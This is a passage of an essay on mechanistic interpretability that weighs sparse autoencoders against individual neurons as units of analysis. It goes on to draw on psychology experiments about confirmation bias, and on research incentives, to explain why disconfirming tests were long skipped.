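If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the right feature is left, at 0.69. But if two features are active at once, one on each side of a third, each of them reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero. The third reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which leaves 0.31 after the subtraction. So the network misses both active features and detects one that isn't active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is active together in only about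 one in 10,000 inputs, so the saving may be worth the occasional mistake.

These experiments prove that a network can use superposition when it has too few neurons for its features, but not that the MLP neurons of a language model do so. The residual stream needs compression more than the MLP layers do, because it is narrower and has to carry everything that passes between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition exists in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because using it everywhere would cause too much interference. Others still assume the opposite. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give polysemantic neurons as the first reason a model's weights are hard to read.

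### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

If features overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from the model and calculates a list of feature activations, f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix W_enc and the two offsets, b_pre and b_enc, are numbers that training adjusts. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation:

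x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

In the standard early version, training minimises this loss, averaged over activations from many millions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the activations any sparser. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

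Suppose an activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. If (3, 4) is a common pattern in the data, training therefore tends to push the SAE towards learning (0.6, 0.8) as a feature. But the loss does not depend on whether the rest of the model uses (0.6, 0.8) as a unit. An SAE will therefore return a sparse dictionary whether or not the model stores its concepts in superposition, which helps explain why SAEs trained on random networks could score so well.

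The decoder also assumes that features combine by addition, and that a larger activation means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both assumptions. Adding a single vector to a model's activations steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the experiments don't show how often a model combines its own features this way. Hewitt argues that SAE directions have no better claim to be natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely.

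### Why testing neurons looked pointless

When researchers examined neurons in 2023, they found few they could interpret. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in their one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started, whose GPT-4 explanations Huang and colleagues later tested, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. SAE features did much better. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that they beat the directions found by other methods on automated scores, and concluded that it was possible to resolve superposition in language models. When Bricken and colleagues announced their own results, they said that the next main obstacle to understanding large models was "engineering rather than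 science".

Researchers who accepted superposition could expect to learn little from more work on neurons. The theory predicted unreadable neurons, and readable ones didn't contradict it, since it allowed important features to have a neuron to themselves. It also implied that a network could have mixed its features in many almost equally good ways, so the particular mixture in a neuron was close to arbitrary.

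Researchers could also have compared SAE features with a simpler method on the same task. The comparison could have counted against SAEs without settling anything about superposition.

### The simple baselines of 2025

Three teams published tests of this kind between January and March 2025, 16 to 18 months after the first SAEs on language models.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts and two Gemma models. In concept detection, a method has to recognise passages that contain a concept. The score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. SAE features averaged 0.695. The difference of means, a much simpler method, averaged 0.942. It subtracts the mean activation on passages without the concept from the mean on passages with it, and uses the result as the direction to look for. In steering,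 a method has to make the model write about a concept while still following instructions and writing fluently, with a maximum score of 2. SAEs averaged 0.165, the difference of means 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.894.

The team took its concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, which should have helped the SAEs. But detection rose to 0.917 when the team ignored those descriptions and used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, so the dictionaries often contained a suitable feature under the wrong label. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

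Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on SAE features for 113 yes-or-no tasks. They deliberately included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some tasks, but adding them to a toolkit of standard classifiers brought no consistent improvement. The team also thought at first that SAEs were good at exposing faulty datasets, but then found that simple methods could do that too.

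In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE was probably discarding information about harmful intent. The SAE features did help the team notice misleading patterns in its data.

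A classifier trained on labelled examples has an advantage over a dictionary built without knowledge of the task. A probe can also find only what a researcher thought to look for, while an SAE may reveal something unexpected. These are good reasons to keep using SAEs for exploration, but they are less convincing as a defence of the larger claim that SAEs recover the model's own features. If a model has a feature for harmful intent and the SAE has found it, that feature should at least fit the training examples.

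Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that larger claim in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If SAE features were basic units, a larger dictionary should add missing features and leave the existing ones unchanged, and no feature should split into others. The team moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, but others were finer versions of features it already had. They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. So the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, partly determines which "units" an SAE finds.

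### Neurons as a baseline

None of this showed whether neurons would do any better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, first released in November 2025) made that comparison. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench. The team used a grammar benchmark on which other researchers had already built circuits from SAE features. The model sees the start of a sentence and has to prefer the verb that agrees with the subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, the team ranked the parts of Llama 3.1 8B by their influence on this preference across 300 pairs of sentences, then checked the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

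Earlier circuit studies that appeared to test neurons actually used the output of the MLP layer. The layer produces this output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a matrix, so each output coordinate mixes thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before this multiplication, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, and most of the SAEs' advantage disappeared. They closed the remaining gap with RelP, a better way of estimating influence. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits.

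Subject–verb agreement is a narrow task, so the team also repeated an Anthropic study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the model's answer from the capital to the state. The hand-picking weakens this as a test, since 23 suggestive descriptions may be easy to find among 257. The interventions are better evidence, and they failed for only one of the six groups, the one for the general concept of a state.

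In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Many of the features were copies of single neurons, and in the later layers of the Gemma models these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. When the researchers retrained a dictionary of about 32,000 features from a different random start, 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron copies reappeared, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. They overstate this result when they write that only neuron features recur. In their largest dictionary, with about a million features, 22,000 recurred, and fewer than half of those were neuron copies.

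The contest between neurons and learned dictionaries is closer than either side's slogans suggest:

| Measure | Who found it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a circuit for subject–verb agreement | Arora and colleagues | About equal |
| 113 classification tasks | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons equal or better in all eight comparisons |
| Keeping the model's predictions intact when a sparse version replaces a layer | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons better, after a small correction |
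| Rebuilding the layer's output | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoders better |
| Readability of the strongest activations | Shabalin and Piotrowski | About equal |
| Readability over the full range of activations | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoders better |
| A feature that responds to a particular two-word phrase | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Transcoders 75.6%, neurons close to 0% |

The "small correction" in the third row is a matrix that the researchers trained partly to preserve the model's predictions. Transcoders usually learn only to rebuild the layer's output, so this comparison favours neurons. The last row shows that detection scores can mislead. Neurons averaged 0.988 out of 1 on the two-word phrases, yet almost none of the chosen neurons responded most strongly to the phrase itself.

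### The claim that networks are already clean

In the essay, Cammarata argues not only that neurons are a good baseline but that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

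This is a proper disconfirming test of the superposition account, and the account failed it in this family of networks. How badly it failed depends on Cammarata's own judgment of which neurons are interpretable.

For language models, Cammarata offers preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each of its neurons multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs often serve different functions, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole.

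Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which features count as related. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. If we saw only the finished neuron, we might call it polysemantic. But with enough imagination, people can connect almost any two things, and the essay itself says that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. Watching neurons during training is a better test than judging the final mixture, since it could reveal unrelated features developing in the same neuron. A stronger test would be to have people who don't know the theory judge which pairs of features are related, with pairs taken from different neurons as a control.

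Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published a more technical companion in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Curt Tigges had also been one of the researchers who took the Einstein feature apart. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

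- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- It used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations. Putting these in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote new text from the description, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

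The first result is the weakest. Random text rarely contains near misses, so an overly broad description can still do well. For example, "the years 2000 and 2001" did well as a description of a neuron that responded only to "2000". The simulation is a harder test because a wrong description would feed the model wrong values.

Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in response to both a prompt about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel. Judged by those inputs alone, it looks badly polysemantic. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

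*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also put neurons through the kind of practical test that SAEs had failed. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the baseline that had outperformed SAEs in 2025. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Unlike SAEs, neurons require no training beyond that of the model itself.

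### Replies and open disputes

The most direct reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared on 28 November. It pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, and repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and counted how many neurons each model needed per token.

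In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold, from 14,000 to 286,000 per token. In the other three families, the number needed rose between 1.4-fold and about sixfold.

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse on a fuller count. Tigges and colleagues left its one always-on expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. The authors have not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, and they think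 the result could be different.

The evidence in the reply doesn't fully support its title. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token and every one could be readable, so these counts don't test Cammarata's figure of 90%. The authors say a labelling study will test it. But the counts do affect how useful readable neurons are, since nobody can follow an explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining a single contrast between two verb forms, and they still list the size of neuron circuits as a limitation.

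testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. The post proposes trying the same methods on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. This seems to me the most useful of the proposed tests, because the hope is that interpretability will explain behaviour nobody expected. A 2.9% rise in average loss could also conceal a large effect on a rare kind of text.

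Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are easy to interpret. That is a reason to want outside replication. Some exists, from Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and Stanford, and from Shone and Dunlap, who did their work at Anthropic, the company that did most to popularise SAEs. Both groups' results support the modest claim that neurons should be included in any comparison. The claim that about 90% of poles have a single function still rests on Cammarata's preliminary audits. It is also unclear how much the weak activations matter, and whether ordinary models are as readable as mixtures of experts.

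### How a method can become locked in

Method lock-in means that researchers keep using a method because their tools, skills and earlier results depend on it, whether or not it works better than the alternatives. Lock-in would explain why the neuron comparison came so late. The evidence is better for some parts of this process than for others.

The commitment to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) starts with released dictionaries. Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, but once a laboratory publishes a set, everyone else can use it for free. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, hosts more than five terabytes of such material, including Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. A student can look up a feature there in seconds. There was some work on neurons too, such as the automatic descriptions of neurons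 in Llama 3.1 8B that Transluce published in October 2024. But Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, did not announce 8.6 million neurons from nine models until November 2026.

Shared software adds to the effect. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a field in which each paper has its own code and its own fixed way of ablating, so anyone comparing two methods has to write software to connect them. They have a reason to stress this problem, since their toolkit is meant to solve it, but the toolkit also shows how slowly alternatives spread. It offers 13 ways to find circuits, and they have tested seven of these, including RelP, only on GPT-2 with the IOI task.

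The same researchers explain why so much work uses the same few tasks. Most methods need pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and these already exist for IOI but have to be written for a new task. Reusing tasks can hide a method's failures on other tasks, but it makes direct comparisons easier. Arora and colleagues could compare neurons with SAEs quickly because the benchmark, code and SAE dictionaries were already available.

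Metrics can favour the method they were designed for. SAEs and transcoders are trained to reconstruct activations from few features, so researchers score them on how well they do that. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons, the reconstruction error was larger than if they had always predicted the average. After they added the trained matrix, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did but still reconstructed activations clearly less well, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have rejected neurons.

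The evidence, if it points anywhere, suggests that training and careers did not keep researchers committed to SAEs, though someone who has spent two years on SAEs has good reason to start another SAE project. Tigges worked on SAEs before arguing for neurons. Several of the Google DeepMind researchers who reported the negative results had developed SAEs themselves, and the team scaled back its SAE research afterwards. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) were still presenting extensions of SAEs in June, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December the company's interpretability team had moved its main effort away from decomposing whole models. If there was lock-in, it lasted about two years and was not very strong.

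Lock-in also doesn't easily explain why the neuron baseline in particular was missing. Lock-in makes alternatives harder to try, but this one would have taken almost no work, since neurons need no training and the grammar benchmark already had code for measuring the parts of the model. Belief in superposition is a better explanation. Researchers who were sure that neurons would be useless had no reason to run even an easy test, or to notice that their existing baseline wasn't really made of neurons.

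### Whether neurons were readable all along

A more charitable explanation is that researchers tested neurons in 2023, got very poor scores, and reasonably moved on. On this account, neurons became readable later because models and tools changed.

Both models and tools have changed since 2023. The networks behind the 2023 scores had an older kind of MLP, without the multiplication that gives neurons two poles, and one had only a single layer. Arora and colleagues suggest that the newer design may fit in more features while keeping activity sparse, and Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 show that architecture can matter a lot, at least for images. AI agents can now run experiments on a neuron, whereas the 2023 project had GPT-4 guess from a few examples. RelP is also recent. Without it, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, so a fair comparison in 2024 would probably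 have narrowly favored SAEs.

But a narrow win would have been important news when most people expected neurons to lose badly. Arora and colleagues also achieved the largest single improvement, the hundredfold reduction in circuit size, without a new model or tool. They applied a 2017 method of measuring influence to a model from July 2024, and got the reduction by measuring one step earlier in the layer. The charitable explanation therefore fits 2023 well but fits the following two years poorly.

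Researchers could separate the two changes by using the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL and on Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and the 2023 scoring methods on a current model. Finding that the old neurons become readable would mean the early tests were too weak. If they stay unreadable, the networks have changed, and SAEs were a sensible response to the models of the time. Cammarata has done something like this for images by retraining InceptionV1 in its original form and following its least legible neurons through training. The deep layers still came out messy, but the neurons were spreading into neighbouring concepts, not unrelated ones. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for language models, though the old models are small and free to download.

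## Psychology experiments on hypothesis testing and the reading of top examples

Belief in superposition gave researchers a reason to skip tests on neurons, and career pressure may have given them another. But in psychology experiments, people who had no papers to publish and no method to defend also skipped disconfirming tests.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether they fitted. He told the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

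Six students gave the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 first gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was "increasing in intervals of two". One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and concluded that the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". All three sets fitted both her rule and Wason's, so they could not distinguish the two. The set 1, 2, 10 would have done so, because it fits only Wason's rule.

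Students whose first answer was right had tried 8 sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those whose first answer was wrong. The first group was also much more willing to try numbers that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. After students were told that a rule was wrong, more than half of the sets they tried next still fitted that rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

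Wason's task was somewhat unfair, because he asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which gave them a reason to stop early, and because 2, 4, 6 is a misleading example. *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing* (Carruth, 2008) describes a later version in which some participants believed the first three numbers were random. Of these, 55% found the rule, compared with 24% of a control group. So part of the failure came from assuming the example was a clue to the rule.

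### Simulated research

Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney wanted a task closer to real research. In their 1977 experiment, which Carruth also describes, participants fired particles across a computer screen and had to work out why the particles stopped near some shapes. The cause was an invisible wall around each dim shape, but the researchers had designed the first two screens to suggest that triangles were responsible. About half the participants adopted the triangle hypothesis. Twenty of them were then shown ten pairs of further experiments and chose one from each pair. The researchers told seven to test their hypothesis, seven to confirm it and six to disconfirm it.

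About 70% of the time, participants chose experiments that their own hypothesis predicted would support it, and the instructions made no significant difference. With only six or seven people per group, the experiment could detect only a large effect. However, Carruth repeated this part of the experiment with new instructions and a much larger sample, 159 people in the main analysis, and the instructions again had no effect on which tests people chose.

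In 1978 the same three researchers built a larger "artificial universe" with 27 objects on nine screens and taught half the participants about the value of falsification. Most participants still looked for confirmation. The few who readily dropped a hypothesis when evidence contradicted it ended up further from the truth than when they started.

In *When Falsification Fails*, Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt later gave a harder version to 20 science students. Half learned to think of several hypotheses and try to refute each one. They reported following this advice most of the time and did significantly worse than the others (p = 0.04). One student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. He tried to disprove this by firing a particle from inside the invisible boundary, where particles don't deflect, and soon abandoned the idea.

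This study is small, but it supports the view that a young field should explore first, because a badly designed test can lead researchers to reject a good idea before they understand it. Garavan and colleagues expected falsification to be more useful to people who already knew a lot about the problem. To test this, they gave half the students a map of earlier results, but the students mostly ignored it, so the question remained open.

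Another change to Wason's task helped far more than instructions did. In a 1980 experiment described by Garavan and colleagues, Tweney and others told participants to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples. DAX was Wason's original rule and MED covered everything else, so the problem was logically the same. Yet 60% got the DAX rule right at their first attempt. Participants made fewer attempts to disconfirm their guesses than those in the team's earlier experiments, and tested the DAX rule by looking for examples of MED. A second team, using a harder version, reported success rates of 88% with two rules and 21% with one.

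People therefore seem to find it easier to test two rival ideas than to try to disprove the only one they have. Similarly, in the dispute over the card-shuffling network, nobody ran the decisive experiment until someone had proposed a rival theory.

### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had confused two things. One is trying cases where you expect the answer "no". The other is trying cases that are likely to prove you wrong. These coincide in Wason's task, but often they don't. Suppose your guess is "increasing by two":

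| How the guess relates to the truth | Example of a true rule | Cases that fit the guess | Cases that don't fit the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Any increasing numbers | Never expose the error | Can expose it |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Can expose it | Can expose it |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Can expose it | Never expose it |
| No overlap | Decreasing numbers (which 2, 4, 6 rules out) | Always expose it | Can expose it |
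| Correct | Increasing by two | No error to find | No error to find |

Wason's students were in the first row, the only one in which a mistaken guess survives any number of cases that fit it. In real life people don't know which row they are in, but they may know roughly how common the thing they are studying is. Say that the guess and the truth each cover a share p of all cases. Because they are the same size, the guess wrongly includes exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If a is the error rate among cases that fit the guess, and b is the error rate among all other cases, then

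a × p = b × (1 − p), so a = b × (1 − p)/p.

For something that occurs in 1% of cases, testing a case that fits the guess is 99 times as likely to expose a mistake as testing one that doesn't. Klayman and Ha compare testing cases that don't fit to searching for people with AIDS among those thought not to be at risk. They conclude that testing cases where one expects a "yes" is a good general habit, though people also do it where it fails.

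### Naming a neuron from its top examples

Researchers often name a neuron or an SAE feature by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. In Klayman and Ha's terms, they start from cases known to have the property and ask whether the guess fits them. This can show that a label is too narrow, but only if the examples cover the neuron's whole range. It can't show that a label is too broad, because researchers don't look at inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive. If the label came from the top examples, checking it against those same examples doesn't test it.

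Take an invented neuron that responds to formal invitations of every kind. In a collection of a million passages it is active on 10,000, and the 20 strongest are all wedding invitations, so a researcher labels it "weddings". The collection has 4,000 passages about weddings, and 1,000 of them activate the neuron. Two standard measures show how bad the label is:

- Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron: 1,000 / 4,000 = 25%.
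- Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label: 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%.

The wedding label fits all of the top 20 examples, but anyone who used this neuron to detect weddings would miss three quarters of them, and nine out of ten detections would be false.

Checking another 20 passages would expose the problem if the researcher chose them well. Of 20 random passages about weddings, about 15 would fail to activate the neuron. Of 20 random passages that activate it, about 18 would have nothing to do with weddings. People often take from Wason the advice to try cases outside the hypothesis, but that would work badly here. Only 9,000 of the 996,000 passages that aren't about weddings (0.9%) activate the neuron, so a random sample of 20 from those 996,000 would reveal no error about 83% of the time.

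### Top examples in real models

The top examples for real neurons can be misleading in much the same way. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of various songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a set of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident interpretation.

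The team then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how it had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most, but in only 14% of the sets chosen at random. So the patterns were not just imagined. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. As a null model, the team also tried random directions in BERT's activations, and both people found patterns in 82% of the sets for those directions.

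Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another because BERT places similar sentences close together. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences change with the collection. A readable list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a special unit. However, these "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's sentence vectors, not the MLP neurons that several teams found readable in 2026.

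Huang and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for MLP neurons in the OpenAI project by Bills and colleagues (2023). Their standard was as strict as Wason's, which required a rule to cover every correct set and nothing else. Even the high-scoring explanations averaged only 64% precision and 50% recall, so they produced false positives and false negatives. They were still far better than "weddings" in the invented example, and a partly wrong label may be good enough to decide what to study next.

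Some later researchers knew about the problem and addressed part of it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites the BERT result and reports that its prompts came from at least two kinds of text. It also concentrates on neurons that predict a particular next word, which are probably more consistent than most. But it deliberately limits its scope to the top range of a neuron's activity and leaves lower activity to future work.

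### From students to scientists

Scientific training does not seem to remove these habits. Garavan and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison of 30 scientists with PhDs and 15 Protestant ministers, which found no difference in their reasoning skills. They also cite a 1983 study of 72 scientists, nearly half of whom failed to recognise a basic form of argument that falsification relies on: if a theory predicts a result that doesn't occur, the theory is false. But abstract puzzles may be a poor guide to how scientists reason about their own subject.

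In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues provide better evidence from recordings of 12 meetings in three leading molecular biology laboratories. Of the 417 results the scientists discussed, 223 contradicted their expectations. At first they blamed the experimental method for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. Methods in molecular biology often do go wrong, so this was not necessarily bias, and the scientists followed up 154 of the surprises. They reproduced 84, and now gave a theoretical explanation for 51 of those (61%).

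More than half of these scientists' results surprised them, so they were not running only experiments that were bound to confirm their expectations. They were slow to accept contrary evidence but accepted much of it once it recurred. Interpretability researchers may well behave similarly when an experiment surprises them, as Wang and colleagues did when knocking out the Name Mover Heads had so little effect. The biology study can't show how they would treat a control that nobody runs, because without the control there is no surprising result to follow up.

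Colleagues who have a different explanation in mind can supply the missing test, much as the second rule helped participants in the DAX and MED experiment find it. This seems to have worked for several circuit claims, where people close to the original teams wrote the corrections. It probably works less well when most of a field shares an assumption, as with superposition. Nobody seems to have recorded interpretability teams at work as Fugelsang and colleagues recorded biologists, so we don't know how often teams reject a control that someone suggests in a meeting.

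## Incentives and publication norms

A researcher who thinks of a control still has to decide whether to spend time on it, and that decision depends partly on what the field rewards. Researchers have suggested several ways rewards and publishing habits might discourage disconfirming tests, but the evidence for these explanations is much weaker than the evidence that such tests are missing.

| Proposed cause | Kind of evidence | What would count against it |
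|---|---|---|
| Conferences prefer new results to corrections | Researchers' testimony; figures only for the growth in submissions | Reviewers accept critiques as often as other papers of similar quality |
| Criticism is scattered across forums and chats | Researchers' testimony, with examples | Later papers usually take account of it anyway |
| Short projects and hiring favour quick findings | Conjecture | Short projects include controls as often as long ones |
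| Funders and companies want signs of progress | Public statements and deals show the interests; their effect is conjecture | Company papers include controls as often as university papers |
| No shared score exposes a wrong explanation | Researchers' testimony about sparse autoencoders | Tests are just as rare in fields that have such a score |

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues included too few users of mechanistic interpretability to show how common these pressures are.

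### What a control is worth to its author

Invented numbers make the incentive argument easier to judge. Suppose a paper is worth 10 points to its author's career without a control, and 11 with a control that the finding passes. Running the control takes effort worth 1 point, and there is a 30% chance that the finding fails and leaves nothing to publish. On average, running the control is worth 0.7 × 11 − 1 = 6.7 points, and skipping it is worth 10.

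Skipping becomes less attractive if somebody else might run the control later. Say that a public refutation costs the author 15 points, and that outsiders discover a false finding with probability d. Skipping is then worth

10 − 0.3 × 15 × d = 10 − 4.5d,

which is less than 6.7 only if d is above 73%. But if the author could publish the failed control as a paper worth 5 points, running it would be worth 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 8.2, and the threshold would fall to 40%.

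Many researchers clearly also want to be right. Wang and colleagues, for example, published the most damaging number in their own study. But whether a purely self-interested author runs a disconfirming test depends largely on whether negative results are publishable and whether anyone else is likely to find the mistake.

### Conferences and corrections

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that many papers failed to separate explanation from speculation. They suggested possible causes: the field was growing too fast, had too few experienced reviewers and rewarded short-term success. They presented these causes as speculative.

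Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest machine learning conferences, unlike journals, generally can't print corrections or force retractions. Authors rarely withdraw an accepted paper voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. A critic can submit a critique as an ordinary paper, but reviewers often don't care about the work it criticises, and a few have ties to that work. One critic submitted to a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

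Reviewers are also unlikely to catch the problem before publication. They have several weeks at most, and Schaeffer and colleagues say from experience that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, up tenfold in less than a decade, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up.

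The example closest to interpretability concerns networks that learn to keep track of their own position. In a *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS spotlight papers, researchers claimed that such networks naturally develop the same internal representations as the mammalian brain. Critics later showed that the researchers had subtly built the representations into the networks. Schaeffer was one of these critics, so this account comes partly from an interested party. Schaeffer also acknowledges relying on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques. The one figure Schaeffer gives is that a critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has only 2% as many citations as the original, but short comments on famous papers usually get fewer citations, whatever the field's attitude to criticism.

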